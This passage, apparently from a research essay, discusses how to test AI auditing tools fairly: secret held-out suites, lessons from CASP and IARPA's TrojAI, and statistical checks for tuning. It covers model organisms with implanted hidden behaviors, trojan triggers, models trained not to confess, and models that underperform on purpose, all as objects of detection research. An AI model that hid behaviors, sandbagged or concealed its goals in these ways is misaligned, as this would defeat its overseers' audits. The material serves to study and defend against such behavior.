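In the third comparison, subtracting the default agent's score removes some of the difference in difficulty, but old behaviors still can't be paired with new ones. Testing for overfitting to behaviors therefore requires more behaviors than comparing two tools or two recipes. A suite with about 30 new behaviors could show fairly reliably that one tool beats another by 20 points. It could detect a 20-point drop in a tool's advantage over the default agent only if the two succeed on mostly the same behaviors.

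### Blind prediction in biology

The longest-running precedent for secret test cases is CASP, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins, held every two years since 1994. Before CASP, researchers usually tested their methods on structures that were already public. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that this can bias predictions toward the known answer even when researchers are careful. CASP's organizers instead collect structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Participants receive each protein's sequence and submit a predicted structure. *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* describes the contest as double blind because the assessors don't know who made which prediction.

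Each round uses new structures, so nobody can tune a method to the test cases over several rounds. The organizers don't have to create these structures because laboratories determine them for their own research. The 2024 round had 101 targets from 56 groups.

CASP's results also show that success on one kind of case may reveal little about performance on another. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report that after the success of AlphaFold2, a deep-learning system, in the 2020 round, predictions for most single proteins are now probably as close to the measured structures as experimental error allows. For RNA, deep learning still did no better than traditional methods in 2024. Almost all RNA predictions were poor unless a related structure was available as a template, and *Assessment of nucleic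 acid structure prediction in CASP16* found no significant improvement for single RNA molecules. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that far fewer RNA structures are available for training. The blind test confirmed that the methods worked on proteins, but a separate test was needed to measure how well they worked on RNA.

New cases can also be easier or harder than the old ones. Scores for protein complexes rose between 2022 and 2024, but the assessor thought part of the gain might come from easier targets. One solution is to run an older method on the new targets. The 2024 comparison included a server running AlphaFold2, which did only a little worse than its successor, AlphaFold3. The maintainer of an auditing suite could run the default agent and one old tool, both unchanged, on every new set of models.

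CASP has also changed how many hints it gives. In earlier rounds, the organizers told participants how many copies of each component a protein complex contained, which researchers often don't know in practice. In 2024 they withheld this information at first, and many groups still worked it out for about 70% of the targets. An auditing test could also release its hints in stages. The agent would first learn only that a model might have a hidden behavior, and would record its conclusions before anyone confirmed that the model had one.

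### The sequestered rounds of TrojAI

A closer parallel is TrojAI, a program run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It aimed to detect trojans, hidden behaviors that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. The program's testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Most of the models were image classifiers or other models much smaller than today's chatbots.

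Each round had a public set of training models and a secret test set, and most rounds also had a second secret set, the holdout. Research teams submitted their detectors as software about once every 12 hours. The US standards institute, NIST, ran them on its own machines without internet access and returned the scores. If NIST had sent the test models to the teams instead, people might have examined them by hand and learned about the trojans.

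The testers used the holdout set to check whether repeated scores had led teams to overfit the test set. For the February 2021 round, with 288 models in each secret set, they plotted three teams' submissions over time. Detectors often did better on the public training models than on the secret ones, but not noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout. Like Kaggle's contestants, these teams apparently gained little from the returned scores.

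The testers then ran detectors from three successive rounds on each other's models. All three rounds involved image classifiers, yet many detectors did poorly outside their own round. One team's December 2020 detectors did well on that round's models but badly on those from the rounds before and after. Another team's February 2021 detectors did well on their own round but badly on both earlier ones. A third team's detectors, however, transferred better with each round, and by February 2021 some also did well on one earlier round and reasonably on the other. In the terms used here, S − R was small but R − P was often large, and a holdout set from the same round could not have shown the second gap.

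The rule for including models in a round also affected detection results. In one language-model round, a model with a trojan qualified only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams' best detectors separated these models perfectly from the clean ones. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the same detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, however, weaker trojans reduced AUC by a median of less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the experiment took little extra work because it used models that had failed the entry rule. Builders of auditing suites could likewise keep their rejected models as a separate test of weak behaviors.

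TrojAI also needed clean models, because false alarms were a persistent problem. Some detectors reacted to the ordinary mistakes of a badly trained model. For auditing suites, the best clean models would be fine-tuned in the same way, but on harmless data. Otherwise, a tool could score well just by detecting fine-tuning.

The two language-model detection rounds had no holdout set, and one had only 12 test models. This is presumably because large models are expensive to make. Auditing suites face the same cost pressure to leave out a holdout set, even though it would reveal overfitting.

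### Custody, feedback and retirement

The keeper of a secret suite should not also build auditing tools. White-box tools need access to a model's weights, so the keeper has to run the tools itself to keep the models secret, as NIST did. TrojAI found that this takes extra work, because research software is often written to run under its developers' supervision.

Auditing adds two difficulties. AuditBench's investigator agent is a commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so it couldn't run on a machine without internet access. The keeper would need an open-weight agent or an agreement with Anthropic on how it handles the transcripts. A secret base model would also rule out existing sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. The keeper could avoid this by building at least some of the secret fine-tuned models on public base models.

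Cost already limits the number of evaluations. In AuditBench, the agent writes about 25,000 tokens per run, or about 22 million per tool over 896 runs. Allowing each group one or two submissions a year would save money and make it harder to tune tools to the suite.

The keeper should not return transcripts, because the transcript of a single successful audit would reveal the behavior. Developers still need a way to find out why their software crashed. TrojAI had a separate server for this, which ran submissions on a few models from the public training set.

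The safest feedback on the result itself is a pass or a fail against a standard set in advance. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest a version of this for scientific journals. The group that collects a large dataset gives part of it to a journal, which stores it without looking at it. Whenever a paper based on the public part passes normal review, the journal checks its claim against the stored part. If nearly every paper passes, the results reveal very little about the stored data, and the journal can use it to check a huge number of claims. The stored data is used up once it has caught several false ones. When a developer tries many ideas and mostly fails, passes are the rare result, and a few of them use up the held-out set. To publish an effect size as well, the keeper can measure it on a second small set after the tool has passed.

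An auditing suite could be retired on the same principle, after a fixed number of unexpected answers. It should also be retired on a fixed date, because a leak could go unnoticed, and immediately if a description of its behaviors becomes public. The retired models can join the development set, much as CASP's old targets become public data. TrojAI eventually kept all its rounds open instead, and its testers ran the holdout set only when they wanted to check for overfitting.

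### Open release or secrecy

Keeping a suite secret prevents developers from tuning their tools to it, but also prevents outsiders from finding its flaws. Wang and colleagues showed that some published model organisms had lost much of their ability to chat or reason normally, and they could do so only because other researchers had released the models. A secret suite could contain damaged models for years, and developers would have no way to know why their tools failed.

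A keeper could publish the development suite in full and ask a few outside reviewers to check the secret models under a confidentiality agreement. At the start, the keeper could publish a cryptographic hash of the list of the secret models' behaviors, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the list. When the keeper retires the secret models and releases them with the list, anyone can check the list against the hash and examine the models.

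To estimate S − R, the keeper only needs to keep the behaviors secret. A test of R − P needs at least one recipe that stays secret until the keeper retires the suite, because developers who know a recipe can train any number of practice models with it and tune their tools to its artifacts.

### Faults that nobody planted

An unwanted behavior that arose by accident avoids the problem of artificial recipes, provided that researchers later identify it and its cause. For example, AuditBench's original KTO models learned to write the user's next message because of a data error in an average of 11.2% of their training pairs. A classifier found this behavior in 2,240 transcripts, 2,235 of which came from KTO models. On prompts chosen to test for it, the developers' check flagged 66.3% of the worst-affected model's responses before the correction and 0.6% afterward, and the few cases still flagged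 were false alarms.

The faulty and corrected versions of such a model make a natural test pair, since a good tool should report the behavior only in the first. But this fault is fairly easy to spot and arose during narrow fine-tuning, so finding it would be weak evidence that a tool can find subtler faults. AuditBench's judge would also have marked this fault as a wrong answer, because it accepts only the implanted behavior. A test with accidental faults needs a judge that accepts any finding other people can reproduce. Reproducibility matters because Sheshadri and colleagues could not reliably reproduce any of the other accidental behaviors their scan had flagged.

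TrojAI's testers also came across faults that nobody had planted. Models sometimes learn a false shortcut from their training data, such as always associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit it like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues report that some methods developed for planted trojans can help find these faults, which is encouraging for auditing tools.

The investigator agent may have read about published faults. A developer that finds a fault in its own model could let outsiders audit the model before announcing the fault, just as laboratories give CASP protein structures before publishing them. In 2024 the drug makers Hoffmann-La Roche and Idorsia gave CASP unpublished data on how small molecules bind to proteins. Those targets were relatively easy, because the proteins were well known and some related structures were already public. AI companies might prefer to share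 their less embarrassing cases.

There will probably never be enough accidental faults to score a tool precisely, but a few could still refute a claim. If a tool that scores 65% did equally well on real faults, it would have about a 0.5% chance of missing five out of five independent ones. Finding three of the five would be much weaker evidence, because that result is compatible with any true detection rate from about 15% to 95%.

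### Building the held-out models

Most held-out models will therefore still be model organisms, and two studies from 2026 give advice on making them. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on many recipes and not treating the result on any single model as meaningful. They also propose, as a minimum standard, measuring how often each model shows its behavior and matching this rate across the models being compared. As a next step, they propose repeating the comparison at several strengths, which TrojAI's experience with weak triggers also suggests.

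Their third recommendation is to include distilled models, which are students trained on another model organism's conversations. On average, students of DPO-trained teachers were even harder for activation oracles to read than models made by integrated training. Integrated training is more realistic, but it requires access to the developer's training data. Distillation can therefore produce hard test cases with little effort, though they may not be realistic.

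Wang and colleagues are more concerned with keeping the model undamaged. They advise using DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning, and leaving out general chat data unless there is some other need for it. They also move the finished model part of the way back toward the original by averaging the two sets of weights:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

For one model with an implanted age bias, lowering q to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before, but lowering it to 0.6 made the bias too weak for the model to qualify. The model's medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning recovered as q fell.

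The two sets of advice conflict if builders treat the second as a single best recipe. Szablewski and colleagues want a variety of recipes, including some that Wang and colleagues advise against. A suite can use many recipes and still apply Wang and colleagues' checks to every model, rejecting those with serious damage. Wang and colleagues warn that builders could optimize for these checks without making the models more realistic. If every suite followed the same recommended recipe, developers could end up tuning their tools to it.

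## Testing a reported result for tuning

Most people who read about a new auditing tool have only a paper's table of scores and, at best, the released models and code. They have no secret suite to run the tool on. Seven tests can help them judge how much of a score comes from tuning. Some require only reanalyzing published results, while others require new audits or new models.

| Test | What it mainly detects | Extra work |
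|---|---|---|
| Gain on development and on held-out behaviors | Overfitting to particular behaviors | None, if results for each model are public |
| Transfer across recipes and base models | Reliance on one way of building models | Sometimes new audits |
| Many tools on an old and a new suite | Overfitting across a whole field | A new suite |
| Early and late versions of one tool | Improvements that don't transfer | Rerunning saved versions |
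| Models with nothing implanted | False alarms, and tools that merely detect fine-tuning | Training clean models |
| Guessing without access to the model | Leaked answers | A few runs of the agent |
| Judging against the wrong behavior | A lenient judge, or stock guesses | Only more judging |

### Gain on development and held-out behaviors

A tool's score can drop on held-out behaviors just because they are harder. The default agent faces the same models, so it is better to compare the tool's gain over that agent on the development behaviors with its gain on the rest. A much larger gain on the development behaviors suggests that the developers fitted the tool to them. On AuditBench, the fairest comparison leaves out the KTO models, because none of them were in the development set. With only six development behaviors and eight others, the two gains must still differ by about 27 points before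 chance becomes an unlikely explanation. This figure relies on the earlier assumption about how success rates vary, and on a correlation of 0.8 between the tool's rates and the default agent's.

A ceiling can also produce a false sign of tuning. Suppose a tool finds half of what the default agent misses. If the default agent succeeds 20% of the time on every development behavior, the tool gains 40 points there. If three of the eight other behaviors are easy, so that the default agent finds them 95% of the time and the other five 20% of the time, the tool's average gain on the eight is only 26 points, although nobody has tuned anything. Dividing the gain by the default agent's failure rate corrects for this and gives 50% for both groups.

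AuditBench's two case studies, one from each group of behaviors, amount to a very small version of this test. For the development behavior, skepticism about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with sparse autoencoders and 1 of 16 without them. This difference is unlikely to be luck, since two equally good agents would differ this much less than 2% of the time. The size of the gain is less certain, because the first version of the paper reported 3 successful runs with sparse autoencoders and none without. The data error that Sheshadri and colleagues later corrected does not explain the change, since it had not affected this model.

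That first version also gives results for other tools on the same model, so readers can compare the two behaviors. Both models were trained on synthetic documents and then trained with SFT not to confess.

| Agent's extra tool | Skepticism about AI regulation (development) | Favoritism toward Anthropic staff (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 16 | Rarely succeeds |
| Sparse autoencoders | 3 of 16 | No help |
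| Steering toward confession | 5 of 16 | No help |
| Activation oracles | 14 of 16 | No help |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

User persona sampling works on both behaviors, so its results show no sign of tuning. The white-box tools work only on the development behavior, as we would expect if they were tuned to it, but a difference between the behaviors could also explain this. Sparse autoencoders and activation oracles read the model's activity on the same 50 generic prompts. A model with unusual opinions about regulation may represent that topic when someone asks about its goals, but a model that favors Anthropic staff probably won't represent Anthropic until a user mentions it.

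Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding prompts from users with many different jobs and employers, choosing them without looking at the list of behaviors. If the white-box tools then found the favoritism, the choice of prompts would explain the earlier failure better than tuning would.

### Transfer across recipes and base models

For this test, the reader makes a table with a row for each recipe and a column for each base model, enters the tool's gain over the default agent in each cell, and marks the cells whose models were used to develop the tool. Gains that appear only in the marked cells or their neighbors are a warning sign of tuning. AuditBench's main results cover one base model, so its table would have a single column, and the development models would be in the two SFT rows.

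On average, the white-box tools clearly beat the default agent only in the row for document-trained models with SFT, and they do slightly worse than it in both KTO rows. The tools' settings may suit SFT models and need adjusting for KTO models. Or KTO training may hide the behavior better, so that the tools have less to find at any setting.

Sheshadri and colleagues did little tuning. They tried nine strengths for each of two kinds of steering, 11 thresholds for filtering sparse-autoencoder features and 15 for the logit lens. A single threshold can't store much information about 12 particular models, though it could still suit one recipe better than another. Greater difficulty doesn't fully explain the results either, because the default agent audits the same models. If a tool were merely unhelpful, an agent using it should do about as well as one without it. The agent with the tool did slightly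 worse, which Sheshadri and colleagues attribute to agents following false leads from the tools. A badly set filter would produce more false leads, but so would a good filter on a model with no signal to find.

Repeating the threshold search on the 12 KTO models with the six development behaviors would help decide between these readings. It would take fairly little compute, since the original search used a classifier to judge the tools' output directly, without running the agent. If other settings produced useful evidence, the problem would be the SFT-based tuning, and someone could confirm this by running the agent with the new settings on the KTO models with the other eight behaviors. If no setting produced useful evidence, greater difficulty would be the better explanation.

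Some evidence already suggests that KTO doesn't remove the behavior from the model. On document-trained models, scaffolded text completion succeeds almost as often after KTO as after SFT. The training against confession used the chat format, and scaffolded text completion works outside it. This is consistent with the model still containing the information but showing less of it in ordinary conversation.

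Chance could also explain part of the pattern. Each cell covers only 14 behaviors, so under the earlier assumptions a single tool's gain could be off by about 13 points in either direction. Averaging the gains of five tools reduces the error, but by less than if the measurements were independent, because all five use the same models and are compared with the same default agent.

AuditBench's Qwen3-14B models could supply a second column, at least for black-box tools. A low score there might only mean that the implanted behavior is weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* checked 13 models for their implanted behavior, and only seven passed. The paper's method then worked on all seven. Dropping the other six was fair because the check measured the behavior and not the method's success, but the result covers only models that show their behavior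 clearly.

The auditor's access can also vary. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that one of its two methods, which amplifies differences between two models' next-word predictions, also works when a reference model with a safety prompt replaces the original model.

### Many tools on an old and a new suite

When a new suite appears, researchers can run a dozen or more existing tools on it unchanged and plot each tool's new score against its old one. If years of tuning had inflated the best old scores, the line through the points would flatten toward the top. It did not flatten when researchers rebuilt ImageNet. If the new suite is only harder, most tools should score lower but keep roughly the same order. If one family of tools scores lower while another scores about the same, the likely cause is the change of recipe.

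Noise alone can flatten the line, because the tools with the highest old scores tend to be the ones that were lucky. If the tools' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, and each old score has an independent error of 5 points, the expected slope is

8² / (8² + 5²) ≈ 0.72

even if nobody has tuned anything. With an error of 10 points, it falls to 0.39. A slope below 1 on suites as small as today's is therefore weak evidence of overfitting. Researchers can estimate the expected slope by splitting the old suite's behaviors into two random halves and comparing the tools' scores on each.

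Recording how much work went into each tool also helps. If the scores of heavily tuned tools drop more than those of simple tools that started with the same scores, luck is a less likely explanation, because it should affect both kinds equally.

### Early and late versions of one tool

A developer who has saved every version of a tool can run a few of them on both development and held-out behaviors. Suppose the score rose from 40% to 60% on the development behaviors between the first version and the last, but only from 38% to 43% on the held-out behaviors, so that a quarter of the improvement transferred. If the held-out scores stopped rising halfway through, the later changes probably fitted the tool to the development models.

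Versions of the same tool tend to succeed and fail on the same models, so this comparison needs fewer behaviors than most. But the developer has to use the same investigator agent throughout, because a better agent would raise both scores even if the tool hadn't improved. The developer also shouldn't use the held-out results to choose a version, because those behaviors would then become part of the development set.

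AuditBench's black-box tools allow a rough version of this test. Sheshadri and colleagues found that prefilling didn't help the agent until they added scaffolding, so the plain and scaffolded forms can stand in for an early and a late version of the tool. The paper's appendix plots every tool's result on every model, so a reader can check whether the scaffolding helps as much on the eight other behaviors as on the six used in development.

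### Models with nothing implanted

For AuditBench, clean control models could be trained on documents about an unremarkable PRISM-4, or on ordinary transcripts, and then given the usual training against confession. The agent would be told that only some models have an implanted behavior, and it could answer "nothing found".

False alarms matter most when faults are rare. A tool might find 58% of implanted behaviors but also raise an alarm on 30% of clean models. If one in 20 audited models has a fault, only about 9% of the tool's alarms will be correct.

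Testing a tool on a few clean models can't establish that its false-alarm rate is low. If it raises no alarm on 14 clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 19%.

A supposedly clean model may also have real faults. After correcting the KTO data, Sheshadri and colleagues compared three of the retrained models with the original Llama and found that the retrained models sometimes invented facts about PRISM-4, such as its number of parameters, or went off topic. A clean model trained in a similar way might do the same, and an auditor who reported it would be right. As with accidental faults, the judge should check whether other people can reproduce the finding before counting it as a false alarm.

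### Guessing without access to the model

To test for leaked answers, researchers can give the investigator agent its usual instructions and allow it ten guesses, but give it no target model. Every correct guess then comes from the instructions, the agent's training data or luck. This takes very few runs because, without a target, the setup is the same for all 14 behaviors, and the judge can compare each list of guesses with all of them.

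An agent can get a good result without leaked answers. Flattery, for example, is a common fault in chatbots, so a sensible agent would guess it anyway. Answers may also have leaked even when the result is poor, because an agent may not recall an item from AuditBench's list until it sees a small clue, and then recognize it at once.

White-box tools that describe a model's activations in words need a further control, because the tool may be guessing from the target's input text rather than reading its activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on simple facts. In a typical case, the target model's input names a country, and a second model must name that country's currency from the target's activations. As a control, they gave the second model the input text instead of the activations.

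| Model | Trained to read activations | Patchscope, no training | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Neither method did better on average than a model that never saw the target's activations. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate on most of the tasks. A tool could therefore do well on this benchmark by recovering the input text and answering from what it learned in training.

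Benchmarks for hidden behaviors are less exposed to this problem, since the behavior usually isn't in the text the target reads. The equivalent control is to give the tool activations from the model before fine-tuning, on the same prompts. Any behavior the tool still reports can't have come from the fine-tuning.

Researchers already commonly subtract the score of an agent without the tool from the score of an agent with it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), for example, measures interpretability tools by how much they improve an agent's predictions. But it notes that improvements on implanted behaviors may not transfer to natural ones, so this subtraction can't replace the other tests.

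### Judging against the wrong behavior

Szablewski and colleagues swapped the judges to estimate how often their tools would seem to succeed by chance. For example, the judge for submarines can score output from a model trained to prefer Italian food. Any hits are noise, because that model was not trained to prefer submarines. The noise level was very low for activation oracles, but many logit-lens results fell below the logit lens's own noise level and so were no evidence that the tool had found anything.

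The same test on AuditBench would need no new audits. Each tool has 896 lists of guesses, and the judge could compare each list with the 13 behaviors that the model doesn't have. If S is the ordinary score and f is the average score against wrong behaviors, a rough estimate of the rate of true detection is

(S − f) / (1 − f)

If S is 58% and f is 10%, the estimate is 53%. The formula assumes that an auditor who misses the behavior still gets credit at the rate f.

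Swapping the judges also exposes an agent that always gives the same answers. The agent imagined earlier, which guesses the same ten leaked behaviors every time, would score 71% against both the right and the wrong descriptions, so the estimate would be zero.

Some of AuditBench's behaviors overlap, which makes f too high. For example, an auditor who correctly reports that a model flatters its users may also get credit for deference to users. Conversely, f is too low when the judge is lenient only about reports on the right topic. Natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activity into text, often get the theme right but the details wrong. In one example from Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for Anthropic's interpretability research, an explanation names a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. A judge that accepts the right theme would give credit for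 this, but swapping in a judge for an unrelated theme would not reveal that leniency.

### What activation oracles held out

Auditing tools that are trained models can overfit in two ways, through their training data and through their developers' choices. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) kept the training data well separated from the tests. Their oracles were trained on about a million examples, with questions about what instructions a model had received, whether a text had some property, or which words came before or after a passage. All the training activations came from the original models, so the oracles first received activations from fine-tuned models during the tests.

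The oracles still transferred to some model organisms. One test used 20 models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. On models that secretly follow encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier tool 52%. A third task used models that hide what they know about the user's gender. The oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three tasks.

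The developers' choices seem to have had a limited effect on these results. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each task and used separate validation prompts to pick the better one. Choosing between two questions can raise a score only slightly by chance, but other choices, such as the learning rate, could matter more. For an oracle trained only on questions about instructions, the best learning rate gave 91% on the gender task and the second best gave 65%. Picking the learning rate by its score on that task could therefore inflate the result considerably.

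Even a perfect separation between training and test data wouldn't make the test models realistic. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that all their targets were narrow fine-tunes. Szablewski and colleagues later trained student models on other model organisms' conversations, and activation oracles did much worse on these students than on models trained directly. The oracles had not been fitted to either kind of model, so this drop is a case of distribution shift, which holding out training data can't prevent.

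Outside users have had less success. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested released oracles for Qwen3 models and found that their answers were often too vague to be wrong, or confidently false when the question demanded details. In many apparent successes, the oracle had recovered nearby text or relied on its own knowledge, the same explanations that Li and colleagues found. A forum post on the same work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports some signal on tasks close to the oracles' training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* changes the training data to discourage oracles from recovering nearby text, with modest gains, and provides AObench, a new set of tests for oracles.

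### What introspection adapters held out

An introspection adapter is a small set of added weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own unusual behavior. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 682 models in eight categories, such as models that act on a hidden trigger or play a harmful role. They then trained a single adapter to produce the right description when attached to any of these models. A second training stage, using DPO, favored accurate descriptions over invented ones. Their main adapter was trained on six of the eight categories.

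With this adapter, AuditBench's agent succeeded in 59% of runs, against 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. None of the AuditBench models were in the adapter's training data, and half of them were trained on synthetic documents, unlike any of the models used to train the adapter. But the two sets of models share a base model, and most of the models used to train the adapter were trained on replies written under hidden instructions, much like AuditBench's transcript-trained models. Three of the seven authors had also worked on AuditBench, so the test was not blind.

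Shenoy and colleagues also used AuditBench results to help choose their training data. They tested all eight ways of leaving out one category on AuditBench, and they say the six-category mix performed best overall. If nine mixes were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, picking the top scorer on AuditBench would inflate its score by about 4 to 6 points, which is most or all of the lead over the next tool. The real effect is probably smaller, because they considered other tests too. The next best tool was also picked as the best of a dozen, so luck raised its score somewhat as well.

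The comparison is also out of date. The 53% and 44% figures predate the correction of the KTO models, and the best tool scores 58.0% on the corrected suite. Ranking the adapter against that tool would require running the adapter on the corrected models.

A series of smaller adapters for Qwen3-14B allows a comparison of early and late versions. The adapter trained on one category of data correctly described 20.5% of new behaviors from familiar categories, and the one trained on seven described 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then stopped rising. The categories added after the fifth therefore helped mainly with models like those in the training data. The AuditBench rates may be low partly because several of its Qwen models don't clearly show their behavior.

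Shenoy and colleagues also tested other kinds of model:

- Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in code. The adapter's output led to a correct description in 57.8% of attempts, with five guesses each.
- On the rebuilt hidden-objective model, the adapter brought out 16 of the 52 reward-model errors, against two without it. The model never stated the objective behind them.
- Two models from the UK AI Security Institute underperform on purpose, and ten earlier methods had failed to identify them reliably. For this test, the researchers trained an adapter on data that included deliberate underperformance. It reported some form of this in 33.0% of replies.

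The last result should be compared with the same adapter's false positive rate on AuditBench models, which don't deliberately underperform. With the adapter, 15.8% of their replies reported that behavior anyway. The difference is encouraging, but the replies usually got the details wrong and tended to mention a password that unlocks better answers, as in the adapter's training data. The researchers had no harmless fine-tuned Llama models to use as controls, and they acknowledge that the adapter often falsely reports behaviors from its training data, especially when attached to the original model.

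Another experiment more closely resembles auditing a fault that came from a developer's main training. The base model already had two AuditBench behaviors while the adapter was being trained, rather than acquiring them later through fine-tuning. The rates of correct descriptions fell from 22% and 26% to 8% and 10%. The adapter still helped somewhat, since the rate without one was zero.

### Side effects that nobody planted

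In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained introspection adapters on a different kind of model. They collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had uploaded to the website Hugging Face for their own purposes. For each of 13 categories of harmful request, such as malware or fraud, they measured whether the fine-tuning had made the model safer, riskier or neither. The adapter then had to report the change.

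They held out models and categories separately, and kept each uploader's models in one group so that near copies couldn't appear in both training and test data. Each cell in the next table gives the share of correct answers for models based on Qwen3-14B, then for models based on Gemma 3 12B.

| What was new in the test | Always giving the commonest training answer | Standard adapter | The paper's own adapter |
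|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 64.6%, 53.7% | 71.6%, 52.7% | 72.6%, 60.6% |
| Categories | 43.7%, 45.0% | 62.1%, 60.9% | 66.9%, 61.2% |
| Both | 48.4%, 51.0% | 47.0%, 43.6% | 56.3%, 51.9% |

The standard adapter did well on new categories if it had seen the models before. When both the categories and the models were new, it did no better than giving the same answer every time. It still carried some information, because it beat that strategy on a measure that weights safer, riskier and unchanged models equally. A test that held out only categories would have made the tool look far more general than it was.

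The paper's own adapter, which processes the original model's activity and the changes from fine-tuning separately, did better when both the models and the categories were new. But the test group had only about 20 of the 213 models and four new categories, so the adapter's advantage of 8 points for one base model and 1 point for the other could be chance.

These models are closer to those in real audits than AuditBench's are, because no dataset was designed to produce their side effects. They are also easier to check, since ordinary safety tests can measure how often a model complies with harmful requests. Yoshida and colleagues used such tests to label the models, so their results don't show whether an adapter could report a fault that those tests miss.
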